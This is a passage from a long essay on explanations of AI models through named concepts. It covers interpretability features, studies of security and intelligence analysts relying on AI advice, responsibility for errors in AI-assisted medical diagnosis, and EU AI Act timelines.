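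Finally, Messeri and Crockett fear that, across science, researchers will produce more work but understand less. If AI makes some questions easier to study, researchers will ask those questions more often and may come to mistake them for all the questions worth asking. They may also regard a tool as neutral when it carries its developers' assumptions.

The AlphaZero study is a partial counterexample, because it drew attention to plans that human chess principles discourage. But its method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations and involve few of those activations. Schut and colleagues say that other concepts may take a different form, and a field that relied only on their method would miss them.

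Messeri and Crockett make a good case that the risk is real, but they do not measure how many scientists have such illusions. They do not oppose using AI in research, and they consider the risk low when scientists use it for tasks they could do themselves. They do not expect better models to solve the problem, because the illusions come from how people respond to the tools.

### What a name adds

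A named concept could make this illusion worse. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad and reductive, and a one-word name has all three qualities. Calling feature 19,746 "prophage" makes it sound fully explained, when the number alone would make it obvious that it still needs explaining.

But the name also made the feature easier to test. *LAMBDA* could look for errors in specific places because "prophage" implies where the feature should and should not be active, which a number would not. So a name probably encourages the illusion when readers take it as the result, and counters it when someone uses the name to make a prediction that could fail.

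Schut and colleagues did not name the concepts, partly because any description in ordinary language would resemble an existing idea. They tested what grandmasters had learned by giving them new puzzles to solve. Solving puzzles is a better measure of learning than a feeling of understanding, which can mislead.

Researchers could test the effect of names directly. They could show biologists examples of proteins that activate a feature, tell a randomly chosen half of the biologists the feature's name, and ask everyone to rate how well they understand the feature. The biologists would then predict which new proteins activate it. If names raised the ratings but not the accuracy of the predictions, they would be adding to the illusion of understanding.

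### Who answers for a published concept

In science, accountability for a paper falls first on its authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many biomedical journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. It does not allow chatbots as authors because they cannot take on that responsibility. If an AI agent names a protein feature and a paper presents the name as a finding, the human authors are accountable for it, even if none of them checked it.

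Such a name is only a hypothesis about the model until someone tests it, so researchers should say which claim they tested. To show that a feature is active on prophages, they need to test it on genomes they didn't use to choose the name. To show that Evo 2 uses the feature, they have to check whether switching it off changes the predictions, as in other tests of faithfulness. To show that a particular stretch of DNA is a working prophage, they need a laboratory test of whether it can produce a virus. Passing one of these tests doesn't establish the other two claims.

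### What another team would need

To repeat such work, another team first needs the exact model and method of extracting concepts. Publishing only the training data for a sparse autoencoder is not enough. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature's number therefore means nothing without the trained autoencoder it came from. *LAMBDA* could test the prophage feature because both Evo 2 and its autoencoder were available.

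The records should also include the layer, the number of features and how many can be active at once. Summary statistics cannot replace these details. Hou and colleagues found that autoencoders of different sizes reproduced the original activations about equally well, but the reproduced activations differed substantially in how well they predicted the effects of mutations.

If software named the concepts, the other team needs the version of the language model, its instructions and the examples it was given. They also need to know how many candidates the researchers examined and why they rejected the others, because one striking match is weaker evidence when it comes from 40,000 features than when it comes from ten. For an experiment with people, they need the test items, the order in which participants saw them and each participant's answers.

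Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from their experiment, so another team could test new players on them. But outsiders can't extract the concepts again, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They also can't find out why the reported standard error doesn't fit the counts, because the researchers withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy.

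## What can concept explanations do for security analysts?

Security analysts may sort alerts and suspicious software, assess intelligence for governments, or advise military commanders. They often have to act before anyone can check a model's concepts, and they may never learn whether they were right. A biologist who doubts the name of a protein feature, by contrast, can test it in a laboratory.

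No published trial appears to have tested whether a concept list helps professionals in any of these jobs make better decisions. The closest studies used either written explanations or advice with no explanation.

### Sorting alerts and malware

Analysts in a company's security operations centre have seconds or minutes to decide whether each alert about a computer, account or email points to a real attack. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes them as overloaded with alerts of uneven quality that give too little context. A false alarm wastes time, and a missed attack may let an intruder steal data. Concepts analysts would recognise include a sender posing as a well-known company and a program that gives itself administrator rights.

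The explanations in *TraceRAG* (2025) come closest to a concept list. The system reads the code of an Android app and reports suspicious behaviour under headings such as "Privilege Abuse and System Exploitation". Specialists from Google's Android security team reviewed its reports on apps that had already been flagged as malware. They found six wrong behaviour categories across 31 reports. In 56% of 25 responses about confirmed malware, the specialists said the system had correctly identified the malicious code. Since they knew the apps were suspect, the study could not show whether a wrong report would lead them to clear a dangerous app or condemn a harmless one.

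*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four other kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind.

| | Accuracy | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s |
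| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 s |

The third kind resembles an intervention on a bottleneck model, because users could sometimes move sliders to see how the recommendation changed. Accuracy was higher with it than with written reasons, but participants found it the most demanding. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but she does not give separate results for cases where the advice was wrong. She also cautions that the sample is small.

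Analysts may also ignore explanations when they are busy. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool in their workplace, and the tool did not make them more accurate. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers who worked inside a security centre instead used AI to gather evidence from several systems and draft the report, while the analyst made the decision. A concept list could build on this by linking each concept to the record that supports it, so that the analyst would not have to search for that record.

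### Following an agent's wrong advice

One large trial measured how far professionals rely on wrong advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent from his employer, Microsoft, that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. He randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst sorted 25 emails. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short written reason for it. Their queue began with the emails the agent had classified as malicious. The third group received the emails in the same order as the second but did not know about the agent.

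The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and supplying a generic reason that did not obviously conflict with the email. The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict.

| | Without AI | With verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless email, agent wrong | 48% | 54% |
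| Harmless email, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious email, agent wrong | 17% | 46% |

Only the last two differences are significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious, and the data support this. But when the agent wrongly called an email safe, analysts who had its help missed the attack nearly three times as often as analysts who did not.

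Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. In each queue, the agent rightly cleared 19 harmless emails and wrongly cleared one malicious email. Analysts with the agent therefore avoided about four false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21) and missed about 0.29 more attacks. On these figures, the agent stops being worthwhile once a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Under Bono's payment scheme, a correctly identified malicious email was worth four times as much as a harmless one, but a company could set the ratio much higher.

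Bono instead recommends closing emails the agent judges "safe" without human review, as the product already does, because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway. This accounts for most of the trial's headline gain, that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. Analysts who saw its wrong "safe" verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks, but under his recommendation nobody would have reviewed those emails.

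The trial cannot show whether the written reasons made people more likely to miss attacks, because no group saw the verdicts alone. Analysts with the agent saw the emails in an order that put those it had cleared at the end, when the analysts may have been tired, whereas the group without AI saw the emails in random order. Bono had also told the analysts with the agent that about 95% of the agent's "safe" verdicts were right, so they had good reason to agree with most of them.

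*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Bono's result shows that such experts can still be prone to one kind of error. A concept list might help them catch it, as fixed concepts did for the lay participants in Bogani and colleagues' email experiment. This would need to be tested with analysts.

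### Assessing intelligence

An intelligence analyst judges what is happening, or is likely to happen, from incomplete and sometimes deceptive information. She often has more time than someone sorting alerts, but her report may influence whether a government takes military action. The government may be unprepared if she misses the signs of an attack, or may act on a threat that doesn't exist if she overstates them. She might recognise concepts such as "armoured vehicles", "new earthworks" and "fuel deliveries" in satellite images.

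US intelligence analysts already have rules for explaining their conclusions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). A concept list would meet only some of these rules.

| The directive requires | A concept list can provide | The analyst still has to add |
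|---|---|---|
| The quality and credibility of sources | Nothing about where the data came from | Who collected it, how old it is and whether it could be a deception |
| The likelihood of an event and confidence in the judgement | Probabilities, if the model is well calibrated | How strong the evidence behind them is |
| A distinction between information and judgement | The concepts behind the model's answer | A warning that the concepts are themselves the model's judgements |
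| Alternative explanations, and signs that would change the judgement | Which concepts would change the model's answer | Explanations the developer did not include |

Readers could easily mistake a concept for evidence. The encoder inferred "Armoured vehicles: present" from pixels and may have used the wrong part of the image, but the label reads like an observation. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires products to give readers enough information to find the sources. A concept list would therefore need to link to the original image and give the image's date and origin.

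Likelihood and confidence are also easy to confuse. Under Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, and "roughly even chance" means 45–55%. In the invented fraud model, correcting one concept raised the probability from 0.475 to 0.75, which would change the wording from "roughly even chance" to "likely". But if the model had only one old photograph, an analyst might call an event likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. The directive does not allow analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

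Even without AI, analysts express confidence inconsistently. A National Intelligence University research paper attributes this to the directive's failure to define confidence levels. British analysts have standard criteria, which the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes. Adding a model's "confidence" score to a report would give the word another meaning.

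### Telling decision-makers about uncertainty

The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how analysts should report AI findings to ministers and senior officials. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) spoke to 30 people, mostly from the British government, in interviews and focus groups. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented results from an AI classifier in a scenario about election security.

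The officials scrutinised the AI results much more closely than they would other intelligence. They were all uncomfortable with models they could not interpret and asked for corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what had caused them. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

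A concept list might make these officials more comfortable without giving them the corroboration they asked for. The model derives the concepts and the answer from the same data, so a faked image can make both wrong. The exercise did not test concept explanations, and it measured what officials wanted rather than how well they decided.

Hughes and colleagues recommend that reports to decision-makers be readable without technical knowledge, with more detail available on request. Analysts would first reduce the technical measurements to two figures, the model's accuracy and how consistent it has been. They would then combine these into one rating and use it to choose the standard words for likelihood and confidence.

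A single rating saves a minister time, but it hides which concepts the model detects badly. If a warning of an attack depends mainly on "fuel deliveries", and the model often mistakes water tankers for fuel tankers, a concept list would let the analyst lower the rating before the report reaches the minister. The list is therefore probably more useful to the analyst than to the minister.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar. That would make AI findings easier to use, but familiarity does not make a model more accurate.

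### Military decision support

Military staff use AI to help identify possible targets, and a commander decides whether to attack. Mistaking a civilian aircraft for an enemy can kill everyone on board, while missing a real enemy puts the commander's own forces at risk. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that during the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System, a US targeting tool, gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders who act at that speed may have little time to check an explanation.

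Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode the system and shot the plane down.

Their experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice included only an answer, although those three features would make good concepts for an explanation.

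On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets are not yet serving officers.

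They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet cadets received AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier trials, or roughly 519, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had kept a correct answer that the AI supported.

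Cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random.

A concept list would suit this task because a cadet could quickly check the picture for "tapered wings". But in the harder trials, one of the three features was completely hidden. A list that named the hidden feature would give her a reason she could not check when she most needed help. An experiment could show half the cadets only the AI's answer and the other half the answer with its concepts, then compare how often each group followed wrong advice in the easier and harder trials.

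### Learning without feedback

People usually learn when to trust a system by seeing where it fails, but security analysts see only some of the failures. An analyst who investigates a false alarm discovers that the model was wrong, but one who dismisses a real attack may never find out. Suppose a model clears 100 emails, five of them malicious, and the company later discovers one of the five. To the analyst, the model seems to have been right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. Bono's analysts relied too much on the agent's "safe" verdicts, whose errors are the hardest to discover.

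In intelligence, an accurate warning can look like a false alarm if it leads a government to prevent the attack. Some models also have no track record to learn from. Participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues pointed out that a model may suit only one very specific situation.

Organisations can make up for some of the missing feedback by mixing cases with known answers into analysts' queues and telling analysts afterwards which ones they got wrong. For a concept model, the feedback should cover the concepts as well as the answer, so that analysts learn which concepts to doubt. But what they learn from old cases may not apply to a new opponent. An opponent may also try to influence what the model and its explanation show, and *SoK* (2022) lists adversaries among those who use explanations in security.

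Secrecy also limits outside checks. Under Directive 203, each US intelligence agency reviews its own reports, and ODNI runs a wider review whose findings go to Congress. Independent researchers generally cannot test a classified model, and some AI laws exempt defence. Hughes and colleagues found no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems in the British government and recommended a formal accreditation scheme. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that supply and demand for AI assurance services both remain limited. Agencies could still keep the model and its targets secret while publishing how often their analysts followed wrong advice with and without an explanation.

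## Who is responsible when a person decides with the help of an explanation?

Suppose a dermatologist checks a mole with a bottleneck model that, like the one in the first melanoma study, counts warning signs and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. This mole has two, a grey pattern and black dots near the edge. The model detects the grey pattern but misses the dots, so the screen lists the grey pattern as present, the black dots as absent and the diagnosis as a harmless mole. The dermatologist accepts the diagnosis and sends the patient home. A year later, the patient learns that the mole was a melanoma and that it has spread.

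The model made the first mistake, but the developer, the hospital and the dermatologist are the ones who can answer the patient's questions or compensate her. Each of them knew and controlled different things.

| | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, the model missed black dots on one in five moles that had them (the developer never told the hospital) | The training data, the display and what the manual discloses |
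| Hospital | The model's overall accuracy, and that appointments last six minutes | Whether to buy the model, test it on local patients, train staff or lengthen appointments |
| Dermatologist | How the mole looked and what the screen showed, but not how often the model misses black dots | The concept value, her diagnosis and whether to remove the mole for testing |

All three are causally responsible, because the patient might well have had treatment sooner if any one of them had acted differently. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) ties blame to wrongdoing with intention, knowledge or control, so a person who contributed to the delay but has a good excuse is not to blame. Legal liability determines who has to pay or face punishment, and some schemes compensate victims even if nobody was at fault. Accountability is the duty to explain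 a decision and bear the consequences. The dermatologist owes her patient an explanation even if she examined the mole carefully and deserves no blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will increasingly cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. He starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to act otherwise.

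With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, a candle's owner is responsible if it sets fire to a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

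His next premise is that learning takes control away from the manufacturer. A programmer can read and correct every line of ordinary code, but a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and people can discover what that is only by testing the network. Some machines also keep learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on situations the manufacturer never saw.

Matthias argues that the operator often cannot make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks. One of his examples is software used to look for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every result, he says, nobody would need the software. Because he also holds that society cannot do without such machines, he concludes that the gap will widen.

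Part of this argument does not apply to the melanoma case. The model stopped learning before the hospital bought it, and a dermatologist was there to check it. Anyone can also inspect its rule for counting warning signs, as people can inspect and correct the older rule-based systems that Matthias contrasts with neural networks. Only the encoder fits his description, because nobody could have predicted that it would miss the dots on this particular mole.

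But the developer knew that it missed them on one in five such moles. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That standard is too strict. A surgeon who knows that a clamp fails once in 50 operations can't predict when it will fail, but we would still blame her for operating without a spare. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers, which is what the developer did here.

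### Why designers and institutions remain answerable

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the gap is old and can be narrowed. Large organisations have always made it hard to find a culprit, because each member contributes only a little to the outcome. A person can also be to blame for using a system she knows is unpredictable. If a military commander with enough training knowingly deploys such a system and it unlawfully kills civilians, he is answerable for deploying it, even though he could not have foreseen the particular attack.

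A proposed condition called tracing is meant to keep someone answerable. It requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to understand what it can and cannot do, and to recognise her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. In the melanoma case, no single person had the necessary knowledge. The developer knew about the missed dots but never saw the patient, and the dermatologist who saw the patient didn't know about them. A sentence in the manual about the missed dots would have helped to close this gap.

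Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want organisations to map whose goals shape a system's behaviour. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars ran over a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the company also seems to deserve some blame for testing unsafe features on public roads, as do the state authorities who allowed the tests to attract technology firms. The company and the authorities both owe the victim's relatives an explanation. A hospital that limits appointments to six minutes to see more patients is in a similar position.

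They accept that some gaps in blame are unavoidable. Suppose the developer had published the figure, the hospital had tested the model and the dermatologist had looked carefully, but the dots were too faint to see. Nobody would have done anything wrong. The patient could still demand an explanation from all three, and she might be compensated under the law.

### Moral crumple zones

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who had little control but absorb the blame, which protects the technological system the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

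One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the cooling water drained away. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Even so, newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. She does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that they acted on wrong information.

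A concept list can misinform its user, as the instruments in that control room did. But unlike the operators, who could not look inside the reactor, a dermatologist can look at the mole. Whether she is a crumple zone therefore depends on how visible the dots were and how much time she had to look for them. If any careful dermatologist would have seen them in six minutes, she deserves some of the blame. That would not excuse the developer, because blaming one person does not reduce the blame that others deserve.

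### Knowledge or only the appearance of control?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations can make misplaced blame more likely. The paper focuses mainly on people subject to an algorithm's decision, such as rejected loan applicants.

An explanation is supposed to help the person affected by a decision understand it and respond to it, so others may assume that she had some control. But the explanation may describe the algorithm badly or name something she cannot change. For example, an applicant who is told that she has too little collateral may have no way to get more. Explanations may also lead people to blame the algorithm, because a system that gives reasons resembles a person who acts on reasons. Both effects draw attention away from the designers, who choose what the explanation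 contains and may exploit these effects.

Lima and colleagues leave the responsibility of professional users to future research, but they note that users may absorb responsibility from designers because users are close to the harmful decision. This could happen to the dermatologist, because having a list of concepts and a button to correct them makes it look as if she reviewed and approved each one.

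Lima and colleagues' argument is conceptual. They cite evidence that people blame AI systems for harm and rely on them too much, but they cite no experiment that compares blame with and without an explanation. Their argument concerns explanations added to an opaque model, and they recommend models that people can interpret from the start. A bottleneck model only partly meets this recommendation, since nobody can see why its encoder marked a concept "absent".

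Robbins, whom Lima and colleagues cite, makes the opposite claim that explainable systems keep people in meaningful control, so that others can trace responsibility back to them. This fits Matthias's condition that a responsible person must know the relevant facts. If the model had given only a label, the dermatologist would have known only that the model had classified the mole as harmless. The concept list gave her a specific claim, "black dots: absent", to compare with the mole.

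The two claims are compatible. An explanation makes a user more responsible if she had the skill and time to check it and could have prevented the harm by acting on what she found. If any of these conditions is missing, the explanation only makes her look more responsible.

**She corrected a concept.** Suppose the model had detected both warning signs, but the dermatologist mistook the black dots for dirt and marked them absent. The count falls to one and the diagnosis changes to "harmless mole". She knew what she was changing and saw the result, so she bears much of the blame if a careful colleague would have recognised the dots. Suppose instead that the model leaks information, and her correct edit erases the hidden information and makes a right diagnosis wrong. She could not have foreseen that, and only the developer could have tested for it. The edit button would then give her the appearance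 of control that worries Lima and colleagues.

**She declined to correct it.** If she noticed the dots and did nothing, the explanation does not excuse her. If she looked and saw none, it matters how easy they were to see. Clinicians in the first melanoma study often chose different criteria for the same lesion, so missing a sign that a colleague would have marked is not in itself careless. The edit button can make her inaction look like approval, even though it did not help her see the dots.

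It also matters whether correcting the concept would have changed the diagnosis. In this model it would have, but in the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, few edits changed the diagnosis. With a model like that, the hospital could argue that the correction would not have helped the patient. This defence is weak, because a dermatologist who notices black dots has a reason to test the mole whatever the model predicts.

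**She had no time to look.** Suppose the hospital had cut appointments to three minutes and she read only the diagnosis. The list was on the screen, but she learned nothing from it. The hospital is more responsible than she is because it set the schedule. She may still have had what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. She could have complained about the schedule or asked the patient to come back, though a junior doctor may have little power to do either.

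### Does responsible use require an explanation?

Ethicists disagree about whether doctors should use AI that cannot explain its answers. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Of the two most influential authors, London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability, while Floridi wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

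Those who agree with London point out that doctors already prescribe drugs such as metformin without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. Critics reply that an AI model's results carry over to new settings less reliably than a drug's. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed experts during training, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen respond that the remedy is to disclose how developers trained and tested the model, since an answer can be wrong even when it comes with an explanation.

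Explanations can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show. One model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia because the asthma patients in its data had received intensive care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be suspicious. London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under existing care, and that better data on treatment would remove the problem. But a doctor still has to know what the prediction means before deciding whom to send home.

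Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring explainability can never improve the best available accuracy, because the set of all models includes the best explainable one. This is true of the best possible models, but a developer with limited data may not find the best one. The diagnosis that the doctor makes with the model's help also matters to the patient, and it may be better or worse than the model's own.

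The argument most relevant to responsibility concerns disagreement. If a model's unexplained answer contradicts a doctor's diagnosis, she cannot tell from the answer alone whether she or the model is wrong. A list of concepts would at least point her to the features in dispute, though without one she could still ask a colleague or order a test. In the melanoma case, she and the model made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to resolve.

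A doctor can account for her decision without an explanation from the model. She can tell the patient what she saw, how accurate the model was in tests and why she followed it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise consider explainability neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation can make the doctor's account more specific, provided it is faithful to the model.

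### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public assigns liability in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

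| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that had found the bleed clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. An AI that had missed it may have helped slightly, but with fewer than 300 people in each condition, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

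Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right and therefore judge a radiologist who contradicts it more harshly. This fits the last row of the table better than the third. Support for the patient fell from a half to a third when jurors learned the AI's error rate. If jurors had thought the AI was perfect, the radiologist would have had an excellent excuse because the AI missed the bleed too, and learning that it makes errors should have weakened that excuse. Perhaps the error rate reminded jurors that some bleeds are hard to see.

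Jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who had reviewed the scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if she had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that a second review might not reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem, as it did in the melanoma case.

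Similar experiments have tested treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose decision then harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarize the American evidence in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, writing that lay jurors hold doctors liable more often for rejecting AI advice than for following it. This may not apply in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability.

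If doctors expect juries to punish them for rejecting AI advice, they have a reason to follow it against their own judgement. This worry may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes radiologists in Britain's National Health Service who were at first wary of disagreeing with software that reads chest x-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it. Radiologists also disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

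None of these experiments varied the explanation, so they don't test Lima and colleagues' argument, but they suggest how a concept list could hurt a doctor's defence. The dermatologist's screen showed one genuine warning sign, the grey pattern, beside the diagnosis of a harmless mole. A lawyer could tell the jury that the AI had warned her, which would be harder to claim if she had seen only the label.

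An experiment could test this by telling some mock jurors that the dermatologist saw only the label, others that she also saw the concepts, and a third group that she could have edited the concepts but did not. Every version would state that she had no time to check anything but the diagnosis. If jurors blamed her more when she could see or edit the concepts, the explanations would be making her seem more in control than she was. The researchers should also ask about the developer and the hospital, because they cannot tell whether blame has shifted if they ask only about the doctor.

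### What a log can and cannot establish

After the harm comes to light, the patient and the hospital need to know what happened. Lima and colleagues build on a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues to keep records of the whole process, from the decision to commission a model, through its training and use, to any later investigation. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already store AI findings permanently with patients' images.

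For the melanoma case, a useful log would include the image, the version of the model, the exact value of each concept, what the screen displayed, the time of each edit and the final diagnosis. An investigator could use it to confirm that the model had missed the dots, then correct the value and rerun the predictor to see whether the diagnosis changes. The exact values matter because "absent" could stand for 0.49 or 0.02. She would ask why the display didn't show the uncertainty if the value was 0.49, or why the encoder gave such a low value to dots that were present if it was 0.02.

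The log would reveal much less about the dermatologist. If it contains no edits, she may have agreed with the list, disagreed without correcting it, or never read it. How long the list was open doesn't settle this, because she may have been talking to the patient. The log can show that the list influenced her only if she recorded her own diagnosis before seeing it. The log also can't show whether the explanation was faithful, because it records only what the model displayed.

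The investigator has to ask other dermatologists whether a careful colleague would have seen the dots, and hindsight can distort their answers. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out. A log entry that reads "black dots: absent" could have the same effect, because anyone who reads it knows where to look. A fairer test would be to mix the image with images of other moles and not tell the dermatologists what had happened to any of the patients.

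A hospital might try to fill the gaps in the log with a button labelled "I have checked these concepts". A click would not prove that the dermatologist had checked them. If she had no time to check, the button would make her a moral crumple zone, because the hospital could cite the click as evidence against her.

Logs from many patients can reveal more about the developer and the hospital. If every dermatologist in a clinic closes the list within two seconds, the likely cause is the schedule or the display. If they correct missed black dots on 60 of 300 moles that have them, a developer who receives these edits can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. There may be more misses, since the log contains only those that someone noticed.

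Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that technology companies usually avoid sharing their data. If the logs are stored only on the developer's servers, the patient and the hospital may have to ask the developer for evidence that could incriminate it. A hospital can avoid this by making its own copy of the logs a condition of buying the model.

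## What does the law require people to be told and to check?

The patient whose melanoma went undiagnosed for a year could not get answers to all their questions under any single law. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates what a developer tells a hospital and how the hospital uses the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and product liability law determines when a manufacturer must pay for harm. In the United States, the legal status of some medical software depends on whether a doctor can review the reasons for its recommendations. None of these laws mentions concept explanations, so whether a concept list would satisfy them is largely a matter of interpretation.

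### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, such as recruiting staff, grading students or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by a safety law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The melanoma model would normally be high-risk as a medical device. The invented email model, used in an ordinary company's fraud department, would probably fall under neither annex, so its developer and users would have none of the duties described here.

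Parliament and the member states postponed most of these duties in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

| Article | Who owes what | Annex III uses | Medical devices |
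|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer informs the organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | The developer makes human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The organisation using the system oversees it and keeps logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | That organisation explains its decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the Act | Not covered as such |

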